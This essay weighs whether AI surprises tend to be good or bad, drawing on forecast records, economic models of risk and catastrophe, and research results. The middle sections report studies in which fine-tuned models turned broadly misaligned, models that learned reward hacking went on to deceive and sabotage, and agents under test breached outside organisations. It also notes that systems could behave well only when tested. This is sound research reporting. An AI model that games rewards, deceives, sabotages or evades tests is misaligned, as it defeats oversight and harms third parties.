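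The boldest public predictions did worse than the scenario. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single person by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* graded as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025, and none did. Forecasts made at 60 percent should fail four times in ten, so one miss is weak evidence about his skill. People probably remember bold predictions better than cautious ones, so a collection like this is a poor sample of what forecasters in general believed.

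The median expert expected too little progress in AI, while a well-known scenario of rapid progress predicted too much. Each forecast would have been more accurate if it had been closer to the other.

### Why a forecast date can drift without bad news

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) collects forecasts of when a single AI system will first be able to pass a fixed set of tests. The median forecast was 19 April 2027 at the end of August 2025, 3 September 2027 in a later listing, and 23 August 2028 in late July 2026. The forecast date moved 16 months further away in under a year.

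Some of this move to a later date would have happened even if progress had been no slower than the crowd expected. In August 2025 the forecasters gave a 25 percent chance that the system would arrive by 9 January 2026, and a 75 percent chance by 5 June 2030. It had not arrived by late July 2026, so the probability they had given to the earlier dates had to go to later ones. By interpolation between their figures, this alone should have moved the median to about the middle of 2029. It moved only to August 2028, which suggests that the year's other news made the crowd expect faster progress from then on. The people answering the question also changed over the year, so the comparison is rough.

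Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have revised their forecasts in both directions. During 2025 they came to expect advanced AI later. Then, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 up to mid-2028, and Lifland's estimate moved by a similar amount. An automated coder is a system so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. So far, their forecasts don't show the steady drift in one direction that can be a sign of updating too slowly.

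### The same people, wrong in both directions

A forecaster can also be too optimistic about one thing and too cautious about another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed predictions about 2025 from 421 people. Half of the respondents thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

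| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
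| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark results well. Their forecasts were almost exactly right twice, too low twice and too high once. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

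The forecasters predicted only about half of the companies' actual revenue. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an out-of-date starting figure. By the end of 2024 the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year. But many of the forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. The forecasters overestimated the rise in public concern about technology, which they expected to grow about fivefold and which rose by roughly 50%.

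These errors are weak evidence of whether the surprises were good. Investors welcome the extra revenue, and it suggests that customers found the products useful, but it also pays for faster development, which pessimists fear. Public calm is good if there is nothing to worry about, but a pessimist would say that it removes one of the pressures that might make companies careful.

### A narrow fault that spread

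To tell whether unexpected behaviour has been good or bad, we need cases in which a system did something other than what people expected. The best documented case is *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name.

Researchers further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for programming help and received code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20 percent of the answers were clearly misaligned. Some praised Nazi leaders, and others said that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers. On a longer list of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent, which is probably a fairer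 measure because they had not chosen those questions for their results.

The flawed code alone was not enough to cause this. In another version of the experiment, the users explained that they wanted insecure code for a class on computer security. A model trained on these examples learned to write the same flawed code but gave almost no misaligned answers elsewhere. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the character of whoever is answering. Someone who secretly gives a trusting customer bad code is probably untrustworthy in other ways too, and the first model generalised accordingly.

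Researchers often call a result surprising without evidence that anyone expected something else. Betley and colleagues collected such evidence before publishing. They gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. These ratings are better evidence of surprise than judgments made in hindsight, but they don't measure whether the results were good or bad.

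People disagreed about whether this result was good or bad news. The obvious reading is that it was bad, since a company could damage a model's behaviour in general by making a mistake in one small part of its training. Yudkowsky, who is usually pessimistic about AI, wrote that he would not have predicted the result and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. If training a model to write insecure code also makes it cruel, then the model has connected the various things people think of as good, including secure code, and developers may be able to strengthen them together.

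Later work offered evidence for both sides. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found patterns of activity inside the altered models that corresponded to a kind of villainous character. Turning up the strongest of these patterns made a model misbehave, and turning it down made it behave better. Training a damaged model on a few hundred harmless examples could also restore good behaviour, so the damage, though broad, was easy to repair, at least for researchers who knew it was there.

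*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports a version of the problem closer to ordinary practice. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's own training process where cheating was possible. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to deceive and to sabotage work in other settings. Ordinary safety training fixed its behaviour in conversation, but the misbehaviour persisted when the model worked on longer tasks by itself. A stranger remedy, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, worked better. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, presumably because cheating no longer implied bad character.

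The fault did little harm because it occurred in laboratories. A forecaster who had assumed that narrow faults stay narrow should have become more worried after reading the first paper, and perhaps less worried after reading about the remedies. How much is at stake depends on whether a developer would notice the same fault in a much more capable system, which we can't learn from these experiments.

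### When systems under test reached the outside world

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken into another company's systems. The same year, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests.

These outcomes were bad by almost any baseline, since the affected organisations would have been better off without them. It is less obvious how much they should change a forecast. A forecaster who already expected capable agents to leave a test environment sometimes should hardly change her mind about the systems, but she has more to reconsider if she trusted the barriers around the tests. An optimist can also point out that both companies learned of a weakness before a more dangerous system exploited it, though this is good news only if they fix it.

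Forecasts of this sort of event are rare, and the few that exist are hard to grade, unlike the forecasts of MATH scores that Steinhardt checked. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents in ordinary use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. A footnote limited the prediction to behaviour that users had not encouraged. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Users had prompted only some of what it said, and the AI Futures Project could not decide how far the incident counted against the prediction.

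### A feared effect that did not show up

The clearest reassuring result comes from biology. Many people worried that language models would help novices do laboratory work that could lead to a biological weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether models make novices better at such work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted a series of basic laboratory tasks over several weeks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

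This is strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent biologists, but weak evidence about smaller effects, because so few people in either group succeeded. The figures are compatible with anything from AI lowering the success rate by roughly 9 percentage points to raising it by roughly 6, which would nearly double it. The AI group also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though the differences could have been due to chance. The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and models released since then may help more.

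The 421 forecasters surveyed gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and similar weapons from medium to high during 2025. The company did, and Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters had underestimated how much models could help people without expertise. On that reading, the surprise was a bad one. But a company can raise a rating as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues say that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, which is different from showing that the models gave such help. The direction of the surprise that year therefore depends on the measure used, since the change in rating was a bad surprise and the trial result was a mildly good one.

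A different kind of good news came in August 2026, when Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI systems working as automated safety researchers had mitigated all ten of the failures they set out to fix. This supports the optimists' view that forecasters give too little weight to how problems get solved, and it suggests that AI may help solve them faster. But ten is a small sample, and a method that worked on three failures in four would still fix all ten about 6 percent of the time. More importantly, the ten failures were already known, since somebody had to choose them. The study should reassure a forecaster who mainly fears unnoticed failures only to the extent that automated researchers can also find problems, or that fixing a known problem tends to prevent others.

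### Why a longer list would not settle the matter

A count of good and bad surprises, even across many more cases like these, would be hard to interpret, mainly because so few people recorded what they expected. Without a forecast, anyone can call an event a surprise afterwards, or claim to have seen it coming. Bad news that many people predicted, such as the use of AI in fraud, then ends up in the same list as news that nobody predicted.

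Researchers could measure whether future surprises tend to be good or bad by extending the survey that Betley and colleagues used. Before an experiment or a model release, they could ask people how likely each of a range of results was, and whether each would be better or worse on balance than they expected. After a few hundred such questions, the researchers could count how often the unlikely results that occurred were good. They would also have to ask people to judge any results that were not on the list afterwards.

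People are also more likely to record harms than benefits. As Grey and Segerie note, the AI Incident Database holds more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Few people would report that a system had handled an unfamiliar situation sensibly, and no comparable database would collect such reports. Suppose 800 of 1,000 surprises are good and 200 are bad. If people report half of the bad ones and one in twenty of the good ones, the record will contain 100 bad surprises and 40 good ones, making it 71 percent bad.

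We could correct for this if we knew the reporting rates, but we don't. Bengio and colleagues say that even for well-documented harms such as AI-generated scams and blackmail, there is still limited systematic data on how common or severe they are. A rise in reported incidents may mean that systems are getting worse, that more people are using them, or that journalists are paying more attention.

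Much of the public record comes from the companies that build the systems, and they may have reasons to hide bad results. Many forecasters in the 2025 survey thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, because a high score suggests that a model could help attackers. Companies reported them anyway, which is part of the reason the forecasts were 20 points too low. The 2026 disclosures were unflattering too. But a high cybersecurity score also advertises a product, so the forecasters' mistake doesn't show that companies publish everything.

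Companies also decide what to measure. Respondents to the same survey predicted whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people. Nobody could grade their answers, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

Self-reports can be too favourable even when people are honest. When Anthropic surveyed its staff in April 2026, their answers implied that AI made them about four times as fast at coding. METR ran a controlled study with other programmers and found a gain of 4 to 20 percent. The two groups did different work with different tools, so wishful thinking can't explain the whole gap. METR also believes its figure is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. The AI Futures Project, which weighs both figures, treats METR's as close to a lower bound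 and suspects that Anthropic's staff overestimated. The project's Kokotajlo settles on a doubling of speed.

Even a complete record of past AI surprises would consist almost entirely of mild ones. In some fields, mild cases are a good guide to severe ones. Earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more are about a tenth as common as those of magnitude 5 or more, and the pattern holds well enough for seismologists to estimate the risk of a large earthquake from records of small ones. Nobody has found such a pattern for AI. A chatbot's insult and an AI system's attempt to take control may have different causes, so a company could halve the number of insults without making a takeover any less likely.

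## Why bad surprises may matter more than their probability suggests

Past AI surprises were mostly mild, so we can't learn from them how much weight to give a severe one. Many people think a bad surprise should count for more than its probability suggests. They may mean either that a bad surprise does more harm than an equally likely good one does good, or that people underestimate how likely the bad one is.

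If both are true, the effects multiply. A disaster that is five times as likely and three times as harmful as a government thinks deserves fifteen times as much weight in its plans. But the two claims affect separate estimates, one of probability and one of harm. A forecaster who gives catastrophe a 5 percent chance shouldn't raise that to 15 because a catastrophe would be terrible. The harm belongs in the decision, and if she also includes it in the forecast, anyone who uses her figure will count it twice.

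### When a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps

An extra £10,000 a year would help a poor family far more than a millionaire. Economists call this diminishing returns and often model it by treating a person's well-being, or utility, as the natural logarithm of what she has to spend. A 50 percent gain then adds ln 1.5, or 0.41, to her utility, and a 50 percent loss subtracts 0.69. The table compares this with a case in which returns don't diminish and one in which they diminish faster. The last column shows the chance of winning a person would need before she was willing to bet half of what she has at even odds.

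| Utility of having *c* to spend | A 50% gain adds | A 50% loss subtracts | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* (no diminishing returns) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| ln *c* | 0.41 | 0.69 | 63% |
| −1/*c* | 0.33 | 1.00 | 75% |

So if good and bad surprises about the economy are equally likely and equally large in money, they still do harm on average.

This argument assumes that the same people gain and lose. Giving £1,000 to someone who has £1,000 adds 0.69 on the logarithmic scale, while taking it from someone who has £50,000 subtracts only 0.02. An AI boom that moved money from rich countries to poor ones could therefore be a good surprise even if the world became no richer. The argument also doesn't apply to lives, because saving a second patient is worth as much as saving the first.

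### The gambler who stakes everything

John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 how much a gambler should stake if she can bet again and again. Suppose each bet pays even money and she has a 60 percent chance of winning. If she stakes a share *f* of her money, a win multiplies it by 1 + *f* and a loss by 1 − *f*, so the logarithm of her money grows on average by

0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*)

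per bet. This is highest when 0.6/(1 + *f*) = 0.4/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.2. The table shows what happens to £1 over 100 bets.

| Share staked each time | Average result | Typical (median) result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £7.24 | £4.50 |
| 20% | £50.50 | £7.49 |
| 40% | £2,200 | £0.78 |
| 100% | £83 million | £0 |

Every bet is in her favour, so the average rises with the stake. But in the last row, the whole average comes from a chance of less than one in 10²² that she wins every time, and she will almost certainly go broke.

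Scott Alexander, who thinks technology has been an excellent bet overall, used Kelly's rule in 2023 to explain why he makes an exception for AI. Leaded petrol and thalidomide did great harm, but people recovered and kept the benefits of other inventions. Building a technology that could kill everyone means betting all of civilisation at once. If people tried ten such technologies, each with an even chance of going well, they would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving them all.

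Kelly's gambler chooses the size of her stake, and people can do the same for most AI work. Developers can release a system, watch what happens and go further only if it does well, as Kelly's rule recommends. Alexander's argument therefore applies only to a step that could kill everyone, and people disagree about whether there will be such a step and whether anyone would recognise it in time. Refusing to build AI is also a bet if AI might have prevented some other disaster.

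A more basic problem is that the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so someone who took the rule literally would refuse any chance of losing everything, even one in a trillion, whatever the prize. But people accept a small risk of death whenever they drive to the shops. To decide how much risk of ruin is acceptable, people have to treat ruin as a finite loss.

### How much risk of extinction would be worth taking

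Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) treats extinction as a finite loss. In its first model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by about 10 percent and carries a small chance δ of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is usually valued at about $250,000, and annual consumption is about $40,000 per person, so the value of a year of life, *v*, is about 6 years of consumption. Another year of AI brings an expected loss of δ × *v* and a gain of 0.1, so people should keep using it until *v* reaches 0.1/δ, which is 10 if δ is 1 percent.

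The value *v* rises as people get richer, because extra money does less for them while they have more to lose by dying. The rate depends on γ, which measures how quickly returns diminish. Logarithmic utility corresponds to γ = 1. The utility function −1/*c*, with a constant added so that life is better than death, corresponds to γ = 2.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction accepted |
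|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If δ is 2 percent instead of 1, the limit for *v* is 5. Americans are already above that limit, so they shouldn't use the AI at all, whatever the value of γ. Jones says he made up both risks. A difference of one percentage point, which no expert could measure, would move a planner with logarithmic utility from accepting a one in three chance of extinction to accepting none.

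The second model involves a single decision that carries a one-off risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people have a 1 percent chance of dying each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
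| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, utility has a ceiling, and on Jones's figures the average American is already six-sevenths of the way to it. Even infinite wealth could add only the last seventh. Ordinary growth would provide part of that anyway, so infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1 percent. Diminishing returns therefore greatly limit how good an economic surprise can be.

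Diminishing returns do much less to limit the value of a longer life. Jones assumes a 1 percent annual chance of dying and discounts future years by another 1 percent a year, so a life with constant well-being is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of present well-being. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A person could accept up to a 25 percent risk of losing the 50 years to get the 67, even if she became no richer. A forecaster who thinks AI might cure ageing therefore can't use diminishing returns to dismiss the good surprises.

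Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. When Jones lowers the discount rate, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives and rises from 30 to 91 percent if it does. This is partly because he adds up everyone's years of life, so a 50 percent risk of extinction would be acceptable if lifespans doubled for ever. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, and he accepts that they would want lower limits.

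### Tails that never stop mattering

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman reached a more extreme conclusion about climate change. People have little evidence about how the climate behaves when it is much hotter than today, so they can't rule out very bad outcomes. Weitzman showed that if the probability of worse and worse outcomes falls too slowly (a *fat tail*), and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, the expected loss is infinite. He called this the "dismal theorem".

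In a simple example, consumption has a 1 percent chance of falling to a tenth of today's level and a 0.1 percent chance of falling to a hundredth, with each further tenfold drop ten times less likely.

| Consumption falls to | Probability | Expected loss if utility is −1/*c* | Expected loss if utility is ln *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1% | 0.090 | 0.0230 |
| 1/100 | 0.1% | 0.099 | 0.0046 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.01% | 0.100 | 0.0007 |
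| All further steps | | No limit | 0.0001 |

In the third column, each row adds about as much to the expected loss as the one before, even as the outcomes become less likely. The total is 0.29 after three rows and 0.59 after six, and there is no natural place to stop adding. In the last column, the losses soon become negligible.

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs both of Weitzman's assumptions, and that the one about utility has the implausible result that anyone who accepted it would give up almost everything to remove the tiniest chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth. He added that people can change policy as they learn more, so they will not simply wait for the worst case. Weitzman agreed that nobody's willingness to pay is really infinite. But he thought the theorem still showed how much a cost-benefit analysis depends on where the analyst cuts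 off the tail, which analysts often do without mentioning it.

Weitzman put runaway computer systems on a short list of other dangers that might deserve the same treatment. Extinction is a finite loss in a model like Jones's, so it is a natural place to cut off the tail for AI, unless some futures would be worse than having no people at all. Nordhaus's point about changing course is weaker for AI than for the climate, which warms over decades. Weitzman's argument suggests that a forecast of AI's average effect can depend mostly on outcomes the forecaster has barely examined.

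### Why it can pay to wait

A bad surprise is worse if nobody can undo it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that this matters even to someone with no special dislike of risk. They considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. Leaving it alone has an extra value because people can still develop it later, once they know more, whereas they can't bring it back if they develop it and then learn that it was precious.

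Suppose a government can let an AI system take over hospital scheduling this year or wait until next year. Once hospitals adopt the system, they can't go back, because they will lose the staff who knew how to do the work. Adopting it now would bring a gain of 10 in the first year. By next year everyone will know whether the system is sound. There is an 80 percent chance that it is, in which case it would bring a gain of 100 after the first year, and a 20 percent chance that it has a serious flaw, which would bring a loss of 200. Adopting now is therefore worth 10 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 50. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80, because the government can then adopt the system only if it is sound.

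| Case | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 50 | 80 |
| A sound system is worth 200 | 130 | 160 |
| A flawed system costs 40 | 82 | 80 |
| Hospitals can switch back without loss | 90 | 80 |

Doubling the good outcome doesn't change the choice. Waiting is still better by 30, because a government that waits gets the good outcome too. The size of the bad outcome does matter. In 1983 Ben Bernanke, who later ran the US Federal Reserve, called this the "bad news principle". When a company can postpone an investment that it can't reverse, only the possible bad news affects whether it should invest now.

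The principle gives bad surprises more weight in a decision even if they are less likely and no larger than good ones. But it depends on people learning something while they wait. If nobody can discover the flaw without using the system, waiting a year postpones the same risk and loses the first year's gain, so adopting now is better. A trial would be better still if it revealed the flaw. With a tenth of hospitals taking part, the plan would be worth 1 + 80 − 4 = 77, because only a tenth of the harm would be irreversible.

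### How slowly to adopt a technology that might go wrong

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to the whole economy. The paper assumes a 20 percent chance that a new technology has disastrous uses. If it does, people find out after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. The damage in each sector is between one and five times the value of what the technology produces there. By Bayes' rule, each year without a disaster lowers the probability that the technology has disastrous uses, from 20 percent at the start to 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40.

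The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as confidence grows. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, the first sectors should adopt the new one after about 18 years, by the paper's formula, and every sector should be using it after about 40. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent a year, adoption should start earlier, after about 9 years by the same formula, but spread more gradually, reaching every sector after almost 60.

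Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should take longer to spread. First, they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the possible harm grows along with the benefits. Second, when a technology improves quickly, most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small part of the total.

The long delays depend heavily on the assumptions. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so society loses almost nothing by waiting at first. If it started out 50 percent better, about 12 percent of sectors would adopt the slower-growing version at once under the same formula. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner rather than later. People in the model also learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not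 they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might instead teach people how to avoid harm, or might increase the risk.

Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A social media company, for example, might profit from AI-written disinformation that harms a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology's use or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer record. The economist Joshua Gans finds that in many situations, making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them beforehand. That is plausible for harms that a court can measure and a company can afford, but liability can't work for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue or costs far more than the company is worth.

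### Why a clean record can mislead

None of these arguments shows that bad surprises are likelier than people think. For that, the most useful evidence concerns how people look for faults. (Allowing for flaws in one's own argument also raises very low estimates of risk, and few possible outcomes may be good for people, but those arguments are separate.)

Suppose an AI system has a 10 percent chance of having a dangerous fault, and it passes a test that catches 90 percent of such faults and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a system has a fault and passes is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance that it passes at all is 0.01 + 0.9 = 0.91, so the remaining risk is 0.01/0.91, or about 1 percent. If the test catches only 20 percent of faults, the remaining risk is 0.08/0.98, or about 8 percent. The system has a clean record in both cases, but it is more than seven times as likely to have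 a dangerous fault if it passed the weaker test.

A forecaster who knows how good the test is will make no systematic error. If she thinks a weak test is strong, she will err in a predictable direction by being too confident of safety. It is hard to measure how many faults a test misses, because nobody knows how many there were.

More tests help if they can find different faults. Ten independent tests that each catch 20 percent will together catch 89 percent, which is nearly as good as the strong test. But if all ten catch the same 20 percent, nine of them add nothing and the risk stays at 8 percent. A system that can recognise a test and behave well during it could pass any number of them.

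Testing also changes which faults are left. Suppose a system has 80 faults that testers catch 90 percent of the time and 20 that they catch 10 percent of the time. After the developers fix everything they find, 8 of the easy-to-find faults and 18 of the hard-to-find ones remain. The hard-to-find share has risen from a fifth to more than two-thirds. The system is much safer, but the remaining surprises will mostly be ones that the developers are bad at detecting.

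A hidden benefit, such as a system's unnoticed ability to help design a vaccine, has no effect until someone discovers it and chooses to use it. But a hidden fault can do harm without anyone choosing it, as when models under test reached outside organisations in 2026.

### Many copies, one fault

Thousands of companies may use the same AI model and so share its faults. If 1,000 hospitals each have a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year, the average is ten failures a year, whether each hospital uses a different system or they all use copies of one.

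If 1,000 hospitals use different systems, about ten fail every year. The others can take their patients, and after a year or two everyone knows the failure rate. If all 1,000 use the same system, they all fail together in one year out of 100, and none fail in the other 99. Anyone who watches these hospitals for 20 years has an 82 percent chance of seeing no failures, and may well conclude that the shared system is safer. The harm is probably larger too, because when every hospital fails at once, none can take the others' patients.

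Something like this happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Flights stopped and hospitals cancelled operations. The update reached all of the computers within hours, so there was little time to learn from the first crashes.

Improvements spread to every copy as well. A developer that finds a fault in a shared model can correct it everywhere in a day, whereas 1,000 different systems would each need a separate repair. Sharing a model therefore makes both good and bad surprises larger. It gives the bad ones more weight only to the extent that harm grows faster than the size of the loss, or happens before anyone can send out a correction.

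### Delay costs lives too

Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a world without AI is not the safe option that advocates of waiting take it to be. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligent AI might be able to cure most of what kills them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, who may die in surgery but will die anyway without it.

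If people alive today have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, its success would let them expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it at once with a chance *x* of killing everyone would then increase life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds when *x* is below about 97 percent. Even if AI added only 20 years to people's lives, launching it would increase life expectancy if *x* were below 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

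People could delay launching AI rather than launch it now or never, since research may make it safer in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as another year reduces the risk from AI by more than the chance of dying that year multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed. The chance of success matters because someone who dies while waiting misses out on a longer life only if the launch would have gone well. For example, suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and halves every two years, and people have a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. The best time to launch is then a little over three years from now, when the risk will be below 7 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent and halves every ten years, the best wait is between nine and ten years. A long wait isn't worthwhile if progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, or very slow,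 because waiting barely reduces it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have the finished system to study, so he often favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years.

The 1 in 40 figure makes delay look more harmful than it is. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 1 percent of the world's population. The death rate is lower because most people are young enough that their risk comes later. With the actual rate, the best wait in the first example would be six or seven years instead of three.

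Bostrom's 97 percent is also far above Jones's limits. Part of the gap comes from longer lives, since Jones considers lifespans of 200 years, and part comes from discounting. Putting a 1,400-year life into Jones's formula, with infinite consumption and γ at 2, gives a highest acceptable risk of about 50 percent. Bostrom also explores discounting and diminishing returns, which usually lengthen the best wait, though not by much in his examples.

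Bostrom's largest omission is future generations, which he deliberately leaves for other work. If only people alive now count, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point to save as many people as would die during it, even if AI could end all death overnight. But suppose a billion people could live on Earth at a time for the next billion years, each for a century. That would be 10¹⁶ lives, and a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by six in a billion, about a million times less than when only the living count.

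Commenters in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that counting people's own remaining years leaves out ordinary wishes, such as wanting their children to have happy lives and not wanting the world to end. The reply was that people also care about their parents, which is a reason to hurry, although caring about their children is a reason to wait longer. This is a fair point, but it doesn't answer the wish that the world should continue.

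Different people will also prefer different launch dates. An 85-year-old with heart failure has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for a safer one. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept bigger risks. If such people decide when to launch, they could respond to better safety techniques by launching sooner, so the techniques might not reduce the danger.

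### Precaution has risks on every side

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, people should not take a step that might do serious harm until someone has shown it to be safe. Sunstein argued that this forbids everything, because regulation and inaction might also do serious harm. The principle seems to guide decisions only when people ignore some of the risks, and they notice the risks of new things more readily than familiar ones.

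Opponents of nuclear power, for example, believed they were choosing safety. Their opposition and high costs both held nuclear power back, and countries that built fewer reactors usually burned more coal and gas, which pollute the air and warm the climate. Delaying AI could similarly leave software open to attack or postpone new medical treatments.

Sunstein still thinks it can be sensible to pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, as people do when they insure a house, provided they also count the dangers that the precaution creates. So a government that wants to delay AI to avoid irreversible harm also has to consider the irreversible harm of the delay. In the hospital example, waiting a year gave up a gain of 10 and avoided an expected loss of 40. If the first year's gain had been patients' lives and worth 50, adopting at once would have been better.

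A similar problem arises when someone multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous harm. In an extreme case that Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging", a stranger asks for your money and threatens to harm an astronomical number of people if you refuse. You don't believe him, but if he names a large enough number, the expected harm still outweighs the loss of your money. Anyone who reasons this way would pay, and similar threats could make them do almost anything.

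Thorstad estimates the risk from AI at one in five million. How much a risk that small matters depends on how many lives are counted. Multiplied by the eight billion people alive today, it comes to 1,600 expected deaths, which would justify some spending but not a halt to a useful technology. Multiplied by 10¹⁶ future lives, it comes to two billion, which would outweigh almost any other concern. Someone who finds that conclusion absurd can cap how bad an outcome can be, as Jones does, or ignore probabilities below some threshold, though any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary. The calculation should also include tiny probabilities on the other side, such as the chance that AI would have prevented an extinction from some other cause.

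The objection is much weaker against larger estimates. At Pope's 5 percent, the expected deaths among people already alive number 400 million, which is serious even without counting future generations.

### Which asymmetries survive

The best reason to give bad surprises extra weight is that some of them can't be undone. This reason applies only where waiting would teach people something and the good outcome would still be available afterwards. A new way to run an office meets both conditions, but a treatment for dying patients fails the second because some of them will not live to receive it. For AI as a whole, the case for some delay is good if safety research is progressing quickly, and it weakens with each year in which people learn little.

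Because of diminishing returns, a person with γ of 2 or more still shouldn't accept much risk of extinction just to become richer, even if AI could make her infinitely rich. This argument mostly fails when the gain is a much longer life. The disagreement is then about how likely AI is to provide one and whether the unborn count. Kelly's rule is a further reason not to take such gambles repeatedly, since they eventually lead to ruin even when the odds are good.

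Hidden faults are the only one of these reasons that concerns probability, and they call for a single correction to the forecast. A forecaster who has treated weak tests as strong should raise her estimate of the danger, perhaps severalfold. After that, she has no further reason to expect bad news, though she should still expect little warning from the tests if it comes.
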